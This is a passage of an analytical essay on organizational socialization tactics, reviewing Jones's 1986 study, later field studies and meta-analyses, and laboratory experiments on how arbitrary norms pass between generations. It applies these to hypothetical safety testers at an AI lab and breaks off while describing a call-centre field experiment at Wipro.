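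The columns do not form a single scale from structured to unstructured. A structured programme would be collective, formal, sequential, fixed and serial, but the table links three of those tactics to content innovation and two to a custodial response. Variable timetables are unstructured, yet they belong with the custodial tactics. Investiture and divestiture have little to do with structure, since a rigid programme can flatter its recruits or humiliate them. Jones later regrouped the tactics into two bundles, institutionalized and individualized, as did Ashforth and Saks. Studies that use these bundles test a simpler theory than the original.

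Van Maanen and Schein offered these links as propositions for others to test, and Epstein's test was not severe. Her seven hypotheses were that an innovative organization would use the tactics the theory associates with innovation, and she reports that six held. She judged LINC innovative from an internal document and an outside observer's assessment, not from the newcomers. As she reads the theory, it allows either result for informal and individual tactics, so LINC could hardly have contradicted it on those two. LINC's supervisors also looked for recruits who were already individualistic and creative, so selection alone could explain why its engineers were inventive.

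Her account of anxiety has a similar weakness. If formal tactics discourage innovation by causing too little anxiety, and divestiture discourages it by causing too much, almost any result would fit her account unless someone measures newcomers' anxiety, which she did not do.

### A doctoral programme on all six dimensions

Students in an American computer science doctorate spend the first year mostly on courses and the later years mostly on a thesis, and these periods differ enough to need separate scores.

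| Pair | First year | Thesis years |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Collective: students take the same courses | Individual: each student has a separate project |
| Formal or informal | Formal: classes and examinations | Informal: students learn by doing research |
| Sequential or random | Sequential: courses, qualifying examination, proposal, thesis | Sequential: the same series continues |
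| Fixed or variable | Variable: nobody knows how long the degree will take | Variable: it ends when the committee is satisfied |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial: professors teach future professors | Serial: the supervisor has written a thesis too |
| Investiture or divestiture | Divestiture: former top students learn how little they know | Investiture: the supervisor backs the student's own idea |

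Several of these scores are debatable. Some departments welcome new students as junior colleagues from the first day, and some supervisors assign topics and expect obedience. For a student who plans to work in industry, professors are not predecessors in the relevant role, so the serial score would be wrong.

With these scores, the first year includes all four custodial tactics, two of the five tactics linked to content innovation (collective and formal), and none of the five linked to role innovation. The prediction is clearly custodial, so by the end of the year students should accept their department's idea of what counts as a good problem and a sound proof.

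The effect of the thesis years is harder to predict. They include three of the four custodial tactics (sequential, variable and serial) and three of the five linked to role innovation (individual, informal and investiture). Van Maanen and Schein gave no weights for combining tactics, so these counts don't determine which orientation will result. Epstein's reading of individual and informal tactics suggests that it depends on the supervisor. A student will probably learn to attack the field's assumptions if the supervisor enjoys such attacks, but not if the supervisor built a career on those assumptions.

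Even a student with a custodial orientation will produce original results, because a thesis has to contain something new, but may take for granted the questions those results answer.

The scores are also sensitive to details that seem minor. If the university ended all funding after five years and expected everyone to finish by then, the timetable would be fixed. The thesis years would then have only two custodial tactics and the same three tactics for role innovation, so the prediction would shift towards students redefining what researchers in their field should do. A funding rule seems unlikely to matter that much, since the engineers at LINC were inventive without any timetable.

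## Structured onboarding and custodial newcomers: Jones's finding and its tests

In *Socialization Tactics, Self-Efficacy, and Newcomers' Adjustments to Organizations* (*Academy of Management Journal*, 1986), Gareth Jones turned the six dimensions into a questionnaire and used it to test whether onboarding is associated with how newcomers treat their role. He surveyed 102 MBA graduates before they started work and again about five months afterwards. Most later claims that structured onboarding produces custodial newcomers go back to this study.

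The questionnaire has 30 statements, five for each dimension. In QIC-WD's examples, a newcomer who agrees that much of her job knowledge came from trial and error scores towards the informal end, and one who agrees that experienced members treat training newcomers as one of their main responsibilities scores towards the serial end.

Jones measured role orientation with five more statements, including "I have made an attempt to redefine my role" and others about changing the job's procedures and mission. A high total counts as innovative and a low total as custodial. The total doesn't distinguish between Van Maanen and Schein's content innovation and role innovation, because someone who changes her methods can get the same score as someone who changes the purpose of her job.

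### Why Jones reversed two of the predictions

Van Maanen and Schein had predicted that variable timetables and divestiture, like sequential and serial tactics, would produce a custodial orientation. Jones argued for a simpler pattern based on uncertainty. A structured programme gives newcomers ready answers about what to do and how to interpret events, so they have little reason to look for their own. Without one, they have to work out their own approach, and some will differ from their predecessors.

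Jones therefore classed fixed timetables as custodial. Van Maanen and Schein had expected newcomers without a promotion date to become anxious and obedient. Jones thought that newcomers with a date are comfortable, and that comfortable people leave things as they are. Both accounts assume that not having a date makes newcomers anxious, but they disagree about whether anxiety makes people obedient or inquisitive. The answer may depend on who can relieve the anxiety. An analyst whose boss alone decides on promotion has good reason to please the boss, while one whose prospects depend on finding something useful to do has good reason to experiment.

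Jones also reclassified investiture as a custodial tactic. He treated it largely as support from established colleagues, and expected newcomers who received that support to accept their colleagues' view of the job in return. He expected newcomers who were treated coldly to rely on their own view.

Jones called the structured end of the six dimensions institutionalized tactics (collective, formal, sequential, fixed, serial and investiture) and the other end individualized tactics (individual, informal, random, variable, disjunctive and divestiture). He predicted that institutionalized tactics would go with a custodial orientation and individualized tactics with an innovative one.

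### The correlations

All six of Jones's correlations were in the direction he predicted. A negative figure in the table means that newcomers who reported more of the structured tactic tended to report less innovation. The 95 per cent intervals, calculated from the sample size by the standard formula, give the range of true correlations reasonably compatible with each result, assuming a random sample. The last column gives the sign expected from Van Maanen and Schein's predictions if content and role innovation both count as innovation.

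| Structured tactic | Correlation with innovative orientation | Shared variation | 95% interval | Sign expected from the original theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | −.53 | 28% | −.37 to −.66 | Negative |
| Sequential | about −.52 | 27% | −.36 to −.65 | Negative |
| Fixed | −.47 | 22% | −.30 to −.61 | Positive |
| Collective | −.35 | 12% | −.17 to −.51 | Unclear |
| Investiture | −.30 | 9% | −.11 to −.47 | Positive |
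| Formal | −.28 | 8% | −.09 to −.45 | Unclear |

These correlations are all large by the field's conventions, but their practical meaning varies a good deal. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 68 of every 100 newcomers whose onboarding was more serial than average would be less innovative than average, and the other 32 would be more innovative. The first figure would be about 59 for formal onboarding and 50 if there were no relation.

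A sample of 102 is too small to settle the order of the tactics in the middle of the table, and the serial and sequential figures are nearly the same. The difference between serial (−.53) and formal (−.28) is more secure. Because the same people answered both sets of questions, its significance depends on how the two tactics are correlated. If they are uncorrelated or, as is presumably the case, positively correlated, the difference is statistically significant by the usual test.

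The data on fixed timetables and investiture contradict the original theory and support Jones. The timetable result also agrees with Epstein's engineering group, where people had no fixed schedule and were inventive. I put less weight on the investiture result, because companies seldom try to strip MBA graduates of their identity. They compete to hire them and pay them well for what they already know. A low investiture score in this sample probably means that colleagues were unfriendly, not that the company tried to strip newcomers of their identity as a military academy does. Jones may have shown that an unfriendly welcome goes with innovation without showing anything about divestiture as Van Maanen and Schein described it.

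### Innovators who want to leave

The innovative newcomers reported more role conflict (incompatible demands) and were more likely to intend to quit (*r* = .33, or 11 per cent of the variation). Being left alone to define a job may be unpleasant, and people may innovate partly because they find the job unsatisfactory. In either case, an employer that uses unstructured onboarding to get innovators risks losing them. A survey that begins after some of them have left will also show a more custodial group than the employer hired.

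### Newcomers' confidence

In the survey before entry, Jones measured self-efficacy, a person's confidence in being able to do what a task requires. He found that it moderated the effect of onboarding. Structured tactics were more strongly linked to a custodial orientation among newcomers with low self-efficacy.

Researchers test for moderation by adding a product term to a regression equation:

innovation = *a* + *b* × structure + *c* × confidence + *d* × (structure × confidence)

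The effect of one more unit of structure is then *b* + *d* × confidence, so it changes with confidence unless *d* is zero. With invented values of −0.4 for *b* and 0.2 for *d*, and all variables in standard deviations, one more unit of structure goes with 0.6 less innovation for a newcomer one standard deviation below average in confidence and 0.2 less for a newcomer one standard deviation above.

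The finding makes sense, since people who doubt themselves have more use for ready answers. If it were reliable, it would matter for safety hires, many of whom have doctorates and strong opinions. But Dennis Laker and Brian Steffy (1995) did not find a comparable moderation in *The Impact of Alternative Socialization Tactics on Self-Managing Behavior and Organizational Commitment*, though they measured different outcomes, so their study did not directly replicate Jones's. Moderation is also hard to detect in small samples. A study needs about 390 people, nearly four times as many as Jones had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction that explains 2 per cent of the variation left unexplained by the other measures. A study of Jones's size could easily miss a real effect, and any effect it did find would likely be an overestimate.

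### Later field studies

In *Organizational Socialization Tactics* (1990), Natalie Allen and John Meyer repeated the main test with university graduates, surveying them after six and twelve months at work. Structured tactics again went with less innovation. The serial dimension was the best predictor of role orientation, as in Jones's data, while investiture mattered more for commitment to the organization. An employer who used structured onboarding to increase commitment might therefore lose some innovation.

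Ashforth and Saks surveyed business graduates at four and ten months, using refined versions of Jones's measures of investiture and role innovation. Institutionalized tactics were associated with fewer attempted and actual changes to the role, so refusals by managers cannot fully explain the low innovation scores. Newcomers with structured onboarding were also clearer about their role, less stressed, more satisfied and less inclined to quit. However, those with individualized onboarding rated their own performance higher. They may have been better at their jobs, or may have had no clear standard for judging themselves.

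Technical staff show the same pattern. King and Sethi (1998), in *The Impact of Socialization on the Role Adjustment of Information Systems Professionals*, surveyed 160 newly hired information-systems workers in five cities. Of the people in these studies, these workers are probably the most similar to the engineers and researchers AI companies hire. Institutionalized tactics were associated with a custodial orientation and with less role ambiguity and role conflict, and individualized tactics were associated with an innovative orientation. King and Sethi write that the tactics "lead to" and "produce" these orientations, but a survey of this kind can only show that the tactics and orientations occur together.

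Stewart Black found an exception in *Socializing American Expatriate Managers Overseas* (1992), which measured how far managers posted abroad changed the procedures and objectives of their jobs. Those who had gone through collective socialization changed them more. Serial and fixed tactics were also significantly related to role innovation. The relations for collective and serial tactics varied with how long the manager had worked for the company.

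The managers in Black's study were new to a post and a country but not to their employer, which may explain the difference. A company preparing a group of experienced managers for work abroad may well tell them to adapt the job to local conditions, and managers who can compare notes with other expatriates will hear of more ways to do so. The result also fits Van Maanen and Schein's original association of collective tactics with content innovation, which Jones's two bundles left out. One study of an unusual group is weak evidence, but it suggests that structure may spread innovation when a shared programme teaches people to change things.

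### What the meta-analyses include

Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina (2007), in *Socialization tactics and newcomer adjustment*, combined the results of 30 articles and found that institutionalized tactics were associated with a custodial role orientation. This confirms that the pattern is not peculiar to Jones's graduates. But few researchers had measured role orientation by then, so the average must rest largely on the field studies described above and is not independent support for them. If these studies all overstate the correlation for the same reason, the average will overstate it too, and its confidence interval will be misleadingly narrow.

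Neither of the two broader meta-analyses includes role orientation among its outcomes. Bauer, Bodner and colleagues (2007), in *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization*, combined 70 samples and examined job satisfaction, commitment, performance, intentions to remain and turnover. Bauer and colleagues expanded this to 183 samples in 2025 and added well-being. The closest variable in the 2025 tables is "job change negotiation", in which newcomers bargain over their duties, but the review treats it as a behaviour that might help people settle in, not as a result of onboarding. The 2025 review mentions innovation as a subject for future research. It also excluded studies of expatriates, so it would have left out Black's exception even if it had covered role orientation.

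So the best recent evidence can neither confirm nor correct Jones's finding. The evidence on other outcomes is much stronger. For the link between institutionalized tactics and role clarity, the 2025 review reports an average correlation of .40 (interval .32 to .48) across 18 samples and 4,502 people. It would take 59 more samples with zero correlation to lower that average to a level the reviewers call small. Nobody has published a comparable figure for role orientation based on research since 2007.

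The omission also affects the advice employers get. In the 2025 review, structured onboarding is associated with acceptance by colleagues (.26), confidence in doing the job (.24), a feeling of fit (.37) and role clarity. It is also associated with more satisfaction and commitment and less intention to quit, even after controlling for newcomers' personality, experience and support from mentors. A manager who reads this will see several benefits and no drawbacks, because the review doesn't include the main drawback Jones identified.

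### Could mood explain the correlations?

Jones's newcomers described their onboarding and their role orientation at the same time, so their mood could have affected both answers. The survey before entry does not solve this problem, because newcomers could not yet describe their onboarding.

If mood were the only thing connecting two answers, the correlation between them would equal the product of mood's correlations with each. To produce the .53 correlation for serial training, mood would have to correlate about .73 with both answers, which is implausibly high. To produce the .28 correlation for formal training, it would need to correlate only about .53 with each. Mood could therefore account for most of the link with formal training, but probably not for the link with serial training.

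Measurement error has the opposite effect, because short questionnaires are imprecise and this weakens correlations. If both scales had a reliability of .75, an observed correlation of .53 would correspond to about .71 between the things they are meant to measure. The true correlation could be higher or lower than the one Jones reported, and we can't tell which from his design.

### Do awkward newcomers get less structure?

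Newcomers may also influence their onboarding. If a recruit spends her first month criticizing procedures, experienced colleagues may stop offering help. Five months later, she would accurately report that she had little guidance and has tried to change her job.

If reverse causation explained these results, investiture should have one of the strongest correlations with role orientation, because an awkward newcomer would lose colleagues' warmth first. Fixed timetables should have one of the weakest, because companies set them in advance. Jones found the reverse, with −.30 for investiture and −.47 for fixed timetables. Reverse causation may still have strengthened the correlation for serial tactics, which depend on whether experienced people are willing to teach.

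Surveying newcomers twice helps a little, because innovation reported at ten months cannot have affected the onboarding described at four. But a newcomer may have begun to criticize the procedures in her second week, in which case her description at four months would already reflect her colleagues' reaction. The safest approach is to record the onboarding from the employer's documents before she arrives.

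### Do structured employers offer narrower jobs?

Large banks tend to have graduate programmes with fixed stages and thick manuals, while start-ups tend to have neither. A bank trainee may keep her role unchanged because the manual forbids anything else, and a start-up employee may reinvent his because nobody has defined it. Structured onboarding would then correlate with custodial orientation across employers even if it had no influence on anyone. This explanation fits the strong results for sequential and fixed tactics, which describe a large organization's career ladder as much as its training.

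There is some evidence that job discretion doesn't explain the link between structured onboarding and custodial newcomers. Black and Ashford found that the amount of discretion in a job had little effect on how much new hires changed it. But this is one study, and the size and age of the employer could matter in ways that a measure of discretion misses. A convincing test would compare people who do the same job for the same employer after different kinds of onboarding.

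### Programmes and perceptions

Van Maanen and Schein's theory is about what organizations do, but Jones's scale records what newcomers think happened to them, so answers can vary within a single programme. Bauer and colleagues cite the item "Other newcomers have been instrumental in helping me to understand my job requirements", which reveals little about what the employer did. They consider this a problem with most of the questionnaire and suggest that it may measure how helpful newcomers feel the organization has been.

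Bauer and colleagues add that studies usually survey one newcomer per organization, which makes it impossible to separate differences between employers from differences between people. If 100 graduates join 100 companies and give widely varying answers about structure, the programmes may differ, or the graduates may see similar programmes differently. With ten graduates in each of ten companies, researchers could check whether people from the same company agree. Without such agreement, they could not conclude that a company can change its newcomers' orientation by changing its programme. Bauer and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Klein and colleagues as a notable exception.

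### One bundle, three or six dimensions

Researchers also disagree about how many things the 30 statements measure. Some score the six dimensions separately, some combine them into one score from individualized to institutionalized, and some group them into three pairs. The pairs are context tactics (collective and formal), content tactics (sequential and fixed) and social tactics (serial and investiture). The 2025 review found all three approaches in use and little consensus among researchers.

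Using a single score for all the tactics instead of separate scores affects the conclusions. In the 2025 review, role clarity correlates .40 with the single score, but .46 with social tactics, .43 with content tactics and .26 with context tactics. Context tactics correlate only .10 with task mastery. Someone who read only the single score might put new hires through a classroom course with a cohort and expect an effect that comes mostly from experienced colleagues and a clear sequence of steps.

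Grouping the tactics into three pairs is still too coarse for role orientation. For the two social tactics, Jones's correlations were −.53 for having a predecessor to imitate and −.30 for an affirming welcome, and a combined score hides this difference. An employer that affirms newcomers but gives them no predecessor to imitate would get an average score for social tactics, and so would one that assigns everyone a veteran but is cool towards them. By Jones's figures, the first employer's newcomers should be more innovative.

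### How large an experiment would be needed

All these objections would be much weaker if an employer randomly assigned newcomers to different kinds of onboarding. Suppose a company hired 40 researchers in a year and gave 20 of them an experienced colleague in the same role and the other 20 none. If Jones's serial correlation were entirely causal, the groups would differ by about 1.25 standard deviations, and a trial of this size would almost certainly detect the difference. It would miss an effect as small as the one for formal training, about 0.6 standard deviations, more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require over 90 people, which is more than most employers hire into one kind of research job in a year.

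## Serial socialization: how experienced colleagues pass on norms

Of Jones's six tactics, serial socialization had the strongest link with a custodial orientation (*r* = −.53). This correlation is easier to interpret if we know what passes between an experienced member and the newcomer who will do the same job.

Suppose Petra has tested models for dangerous abilities at a frontier lab for three years, and the lab asks her to train a recruit named Sam. Sam begins by copying her. He watches how she runs a test, which results she puts on the first page of a report, and how long she waits before following up with a manager who has not replied. She does not present most of this as a lesson and may not know she is teaching it.

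Petra also explains events to Sam. When a model gives an alarming answer, she tells him that the question was badly worded. She may well be right, and Sam has no basis for another explanation. After a few dozen such cases, he checks the wording before he considers whether the model is dangerous.

Sam learns which questions belong to the job from how Petra, an experienced colleague, reacts to them. When he asks whether a test could be more sensitive, she spends the afternoon on it with him. When he asks whether the lab ought to train its next model, she says that other people decide that and goes back to work. An afternoon of an expert's attention is a considerable reward for a newcomer, so he will probably ask more questions like the first, even though she did not punish him for the second.

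A year later Sam trains Lena and tells her that alarming answers usually come from badly worded questions. Petra knew the cases behind that rule and some exceptions to it. Sam knows the rule and a few of the cases. Lena knows only the rule, so she cannot easily tell when it is wrong.

### Training by a predecessor and mentoring

Serial socialization doesn't require a predecessor to be supportive, just as mentoring doesn't require a mentor to have done the newcomer's job. If Petra were cold to Sam and never advised him, she would still be socializing him serially, because he would be learning the job from someone who holds it.

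The distinction affects how to classify Epstein's engineering group, LINC. Eleven of the 13 supervisors there described guidance by senior people, and some newcomers had an official mentor for technical work. Epstein still classified the group as disjunctive, because it was growing too fast to have many established people to imitate and nobody showed engineers how a career there should go. She conceded that the mentors might count as role models. By Van Maanen and Schein's definition they probably should, since a senior engineer who guides a new one has held the same kind of role. The group's training would then be partly serial, and only five of her seven hypotheses would clearly hold, rather than six.

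LINC's engineers were inventive, so veterans who are innovators themselves can apparently train innovators. Jones's correlation averages over veterans of every kind, and he did not ask what they were like. The correlation may be strongly negative only because most veterans do their jobs in the usual way.

### Handing down an arbitrary norm

In a workplace, it is hard to tell apart what newcomers learned from colleagues and what they would have concluded alone. Social psychologists have made this distinction in the laboratory using the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Because there is no real movement to measure, people who estimate it aloud rely on one another's estimates.

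Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the illusion in *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture* (1961). They formed groups of two to four people, one to three of whom were plants working for the experimenters. The plants said that the light moved 15 or 16 inches, while people in groups without plants said about 4. After each round, or generation, the experimenters replaced one member with someone new, starting with the plants. The exaggeration persisted for several generations after the last plant left, but in every condition the estimates fell sharply towards 4 inches. Starting with more plants made little clear difference. Jacobs and Campbell suggested that each newcomer gave somewhat lower estimates than the people he learned from, and then became a teacher himself.

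In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, MacNeil and Sherif asked whether a more believable norm would last longer. They put high school boys in groups of four, initially three plants and one naive boy. Each boy gave 30 estimates per generation, and the groups continued for eight generations after the last plant left. In some groups the plants gave a moderately exaggerated range of 9 to 15 inches, and in others an extreme range of 15 to 21. Groups without plants started at a median of 6 inches and settled at about 4.5.

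| Generation | Moderate norm: group median | Moderate norm: newest boy's estimates in range | Extreme norm: group median | Extreme norm: newest boy's estimates in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last with a plant | 12.0 in | 95% | 16.5 in | 69% |
| 1st without plants | 11.2 in | 93% | 16.5 in | 55% |
| 2nd | 10.5 in | 82% | 12.5 in | 23% |
| 4th | 9.5 in | 70% | 7.7 in | 5% |
| 6th | 8.2 in | 29% | 6.5 in | 0% |
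| 8th | 7.5 in | 25% | 6.0 in | 0% |

If the boys would have estimated 4.5 inches on their own, the extreme norm had lost half of its excess over that figure by the third generation without plants, and the moderate norm had done so by the eighth. If a share *s* of the excess survives each replacement, *s*ᵏ remains after *k* replacements. On average, *s* was about 0.89 for the moderate norm and 0.74 for the extreme one. At 0.89, about 10 per cent of the excess would remain after twenty replacements.

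These rates overstate how well newcomers learned the norm, because three of the four boys stayed at each step and could repeat their earlier estimates. The newest boy's estimates are a better measure of what a newcomer had learned. With only two groups in each condition, the exact figures are also unreliable, though the difference between the moderate and extreme norms is clear.

Karl Weick and David Gilfillan obtained a similar result with a task that had a correct answer, in *Fate of arbitrary traditions in a laboratory microculture* (1971). Three men who could not communicate each had to choose a number from 0 to 10 so that the three numbers added up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters gave some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and replaced one member at a time for 11 generations. Groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an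 easier one by the fourth generation. Those with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures were just as easy. The experimenters told each newcomer the group's procedure, so newcomers did not learn it only from veterans.

MacNeil and Sherif point out that their participants had nothing at stake. People hold political and religious attitudes for much longer, sometimes after those attitudes have stopped being useful. Employees also have careers to protect, and an employer can dismiss someone whose estimates drift.

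In the experiments, newcomers' own perception of the light wore the norm down. Clearer evidence should wear a norm down faster. When Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, a task with an obvious answer, only about 37 per cent of their judgments showed the influence of a unanimous group of confederates. Whether a model is safe enough to release is seldom that obvious, so Sam will depend on Petra more than Asch's participants depended on their group. The views he arrives with then play the part that newcomers' own perception played in the experiments. If most recruits arrive worried about the lab's plans, a complacent team should gradually become less complacent, and if most arrive approving of them, a critical team should soften.

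### Norms attached to an office

In the experiments of 1961 and 1971, nobody had any special position. Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, used the light illusion to test whether a position makes a difference. Some participants understood that they were simply working with another person, others that they both belonged to an organization, and others, in the most institutional setting, that the experienced person held a titled office in it. The more institutional the setting, the more uniformly participants passed on the estimates, the better they maintained them, and the more they resisted attempts to change them.

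Zucker (1987) later described institutionalized practices as rule-like and part of a formal structure that does not depend on particular people. Sam may drop Petra's habit of blaming the wording once she leaves, because he can see it as her quirk. If the lab creates a test reviewer post that includes checking the wording, the next reviewer will probably keep the habit, whether or not it is a good one.

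### A veteran who is the team's main critic

Suppose the lab asks Moira, the tester who writes letters to its leadership opposing the next model, to train a recruit called Tomas. He would probably learn to run the tests her way and to see writing such letters as part of a tester's job. Tomas would then have a custodial orientation and also challenge the lab's strategy.

Serial socialization passes on what experienced colleagues do, which may include dissent. The prediction that it makes newcomers compliant therefore depends on those colleagues being compliant, which a lab can influence by choosing who does the training.

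Dissent is probably harder to pass on than a test routine, though. The whole team approves when Tomas runs the tests properly, but only Moira approves of the letters. If he sees that the leadership never replies to her and promotes a quieter colleague instead, he may learn to keep his doubts to himself. But if he already shared her doubts when he joined the lab, he needs little teaching, and her example mainly shows him that a tester can voice them and stay employed.

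Newcomers can also keep repeating an objection they learned from a colleague after the reasons for it no longer hold. Suppose researchers found a reliable way to predict from tests how a new model would behave in ordinary use. Moira worked out her objection herself, so she would see that it no longer held. Tomas might keep repeating it, just as Lena repeats the rule about badly worded questions, and his dissent would then be no more independent than her agreement. To judge for himself, he needs to know what evidence would change Moira's mind.

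### Several veterans, or none

If Tomas spends three months with Moira and the next three with Petra, who thinks the letters are a waste of time, he cannot copy both. He may compare their reasons, which a lab that values independent judgment should want. He may also decide that their disagreement is a matter of temperament, or side with whoever writes his appraisal.

The order in which Tomas meets them may matter too. In *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms*, Zhou, Liu and Ho (2015) had participants play a version of the trust game with a succession of different groups. In this game, one player hands money to another in the hope of getting some back. Earlier groups affected how cooperatively people played later, and the first group had more influence than the most recent. By analogy, Tomas would lean towards Moira, whom he meets first. The analogy is loose, since the players, unlike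 Tomas, did not need a reference from their first partners.

A norm can survive disagreement among veterans. MacNeil and Sherif argue that norms normally allow a range of behaviour, and that Jacobs and Campbell's norm collapsed partly because its range, 15 to 16 inches, left almost no room for variation. If so, a team that expects members to take test results seriously but tolerates different conclusions may pass on that expectation better than a team with one approved conclusion. The argument is plausible but untested, because the two exaggerated norms in MacNeil and Sherif's experiment were equally wide. Comparing their results with Jacobs and Campbell's does not settle the question either, because MacNeil and Sherif seated participants twice as far from the light.

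In a team where everyone is new, serial socialization cannot happen, and members take their norms from a manager, a neighbouring team or their previous employers. They soon become veterans themselves, and their choices may last on matters where later newcomers see no reason to prefer something else. Weick and Gilfillan's experiment supports this, because later members kept the founders' easy procedures although they had equally good alternatives. MacNeil and Sherif's groups without planted members are weaker evidence. They kept much the same norm for eight generations, but later boys would probably have given similar estimates without any teaching, and the founders' median of 6 inches had fallen to 4 by the third generation.

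Fast growth produces a similar situation even in a team that has veterans. At LINC, the people introducing newcomers had often arrived recently themselves. One supervisor told Epstein about a recruit who arrived on his first day to find that the person who hired him had left the company. MacNeil and Sherif describe how enlisted men in the United States Army before the Second World War addressed officers in the third person, as in "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers imposed this on the first conscripts with some success, but a year into the war only a few old-timers still did it. The conscripts were numerous, few of them meant to stay, and many could hope to become officers. A lab that doubled its safety staff in a year might lose its customs in the same way, including a custom of arguing with leadership.

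### What veterans do and want

Most studies of how colleagues help newcomers survey only the newcomers. Dunn (2017), in *There are two sides to every story*, surveyed 115 pairs of a newcomer and a more experienced coworker. Of the veterans, 72 per cent did not regard helping newcomers as an extra demand. Dunn finds this encouraging, but it may also mean that veterans hardly notice when they are teaching, and so are unlikely to think about what they teach. Veterans who resented their newcomers may also have been less likely to take part.

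Dunn also found that newcomers adjusted better when veterans had more assessment knowledge self-efficacy, a kind of confidence in their own knowledge. Veterans reported their confidence and newcomers reported their adjustment, so one person's mood cannot explain the link. The veterans' confidence was also linked to their own well-being and job attitudes, but mood could explain that link because both answers came from the same person.

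The adjustment measures, such as role clarity and feeling accepted, do not show whether newcomers came to share their veterans' opinions. Researchers could find out by asking each veteran about the employer's plans before the newcomer arrives, and asking the newcomer before and after training. If newcomers move towards their own trainer's view, whether the trainer supports or opposes the plans, the veterans are passing on their opinions. If all the newcomers move towards the employer's view, some other influence is stronger.

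The supervisors Epstein interviewed were mostly concerned with practical matters. One did not want newcomers to spend their first day wondering where their office was. Another started them on small projects away from the critical path, where delays would matter less. A third thought that many recruits failed because of their supervisors and that more supervision might help, though a colleague insisted that good people do not flounder. Supervisors generally saw their job as supporting newcomers' abilities rather than moulding the newcomers themselves. They also chose recruits who already fitted in, and one claimed he could recognize a LINC person on an airplane, so newcomers may have needed little moulding.

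## Affirming or stripping away a newcomer's previous identity

The supervisors at LINC chose recruits who already fitted in. An employer that hires someone who doesn't fit has to decide, even if only implicitly, how much of that person's earlier outlook to accept. Kuang's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *From Outsiders to Insiders*, quotes Van Maanen and Schein, who wrote that investiture affirms "the viability and usefulness" of what newcomers bring, while divestiture "seeks to deny and strip away certain personal characteristics".

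An organization can affirm one of a newcomer's characteristics while stripping away another. A criminal defence firm, for example, may value a former prosecutor's skill in court but expect her to lose her distaste for defending people she thinks are guilty.

### Support and the freedom to keep one's values

Jones measured investiture with five statements. Two cover whether colleagues have been supportive and whether they have gone out of their way to help. A third covers whether the newcomer has been made to feel that her skills are important. The last two, which are reverse-scored, cover whether she has had to change her attitudes and values to be accepted, and whether experienced members kept her at a distance until she conformed.

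Suppose two newcomers, Asha and Ben, answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| My skills are important here | 6 | 5 |
| My colleagues are supportive | 7 | 3 |
| My colleagues go out of their way to help | 7 | 2 |
| I had to change my values to be accepted | 6, counts as 2 | 1, counts as 7 |
| Members kept me at a distance until I conformed | 2, counts as 6 | 3, counts as 5 |
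| Average investiture score | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Asha scores higher than Ben for having her identity affirmed, even though she gave up some of her values and he kept all of his. Her answers about her colleagues' kindness outweigh the one answer that records the change. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that Asha's employer had not changed her.

According to Kuang, some studies treat divestiture as actively discouraging self-expression, while others treat it as neglecting newcomers until they meet expectations. Investiture also correlates only weakly with the other tactics in Jones's structured bundle.

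Kuang built separate scales and found that investiture and divestiture were related but distinct, so a newcomer can experience a lot of both. However, she defines divestiture mildly, as reinforcing the organization's values. Most employers could praise a recruit's skills while teaching her the company's values, but probably fewer could affirm a person's values while stripping them away. In Kuang's second study, only investiture increased newcomers' sense of inclusion, which in turn predicted satisfaction and attachment to the job.

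### Where the two theories disagree

Van Maanen and Schein linked investiture to an innovative orientation, while Jones linked it to a custodial one. Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate support from colleagues from the freedom to keep one's values, because Van Maanen and Schein's prediction depends mainly on that freedom and Jones's depends mainly on support.

| Newcomer's experience | Van Maanen and Schein expect | Jones would expect |
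|---|---|---|
| Warm colleagues, kept own values | Innovation | Custodial |
| Warm colleagues, had to change | Custodial | Custodial |
| Cold colleagues, kept own values | Innovation | Innovation |
| Cold colleagues, had to change | Custodial | Innovation |

The theories conflict only in the first and last rows. The last row describes a military academy, and Jones's data on MBA graduates are barely relevant to it. The first row describes an academic whom a company courts and leaves alone. Jones's data do count against Van Maanen and Schein in that case, although he did not separate people who kept their values from people like Asha.

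Jones's reasoning about the people in the last row also has a weakness, because it assumes that newcomers without support will find their own answers. *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?*, by Daniel Cable, Francesca Gino and Bradley Staats, cites research by Jennifer Mueller and colleagues in which people who wanted to reduce uncertainty showed an implicit bias against new ideas. An anxious recruit may therefore imitate whoever is nearest. Cable, Gino and Staats also object that Jones's scale treats individualized socialization as an absence of effort by the employer. Van Maanen and Schein had imagined organizations that deliberately built on what a recruit brought, which the scale cannot detect.

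### Police recruits

Van Maanen saw divestiture first-hand when he went through a police academy in a large American city as a recruit and then rode with officers on patrol. *Observations on the Making of Policemen* (1973) describes an academy that put recruits into uniform, drilled them, and punished them for trivial mistakes such as lateness. The staff treated them as if they knew nothing useful. Recruits learned that they could count on their classmates, but not senior officers, to protect them. Once on the street, they heard from veterans that most of the academy's teaching was useless.

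Van Maanen also gave recruits questionnaires over their first months and reported the results in *Police Socialization* (1975). The recruits joined highly motivated, but their motivation fell quickly. He summarized their eventual outlook as "lay low, don't make waves".

This fits the prediction that stripping people of their previous identity produces a custodial orientation. The department had replaced the recruits' ideas about police work without making them enthusiastic about its own. An officer who lies low will follow the patrol routine and will not report a colleague for breaking the rules, so divestiture can keep people quiet even when it hasn't persuaded them. But Van Maanen had no comparison group, and every recruit also trained with a veteran on patrol. This serial socialization could have produced the same caution without the academy.

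### The experiment at Wipro

Cable, Gino and Staats ran their field experiment at Wipro BPO, an Indian company that answers customer calls for other firms, for example about airline tickets or printers. Indian call centres lost between 50 and 70 per cent of their staff each year. Employers often expected agents to adopt a Western accent and manner, so the job already included some divestiture.

Agents joined in batches of 15 to 25. Between November 2010 and January 2011, the researchers assigned each batch to one of three conditions. The control group had Wipro's usual introduction, which focused on skills. The other two groups had the same training plus one extra hour on their first day.

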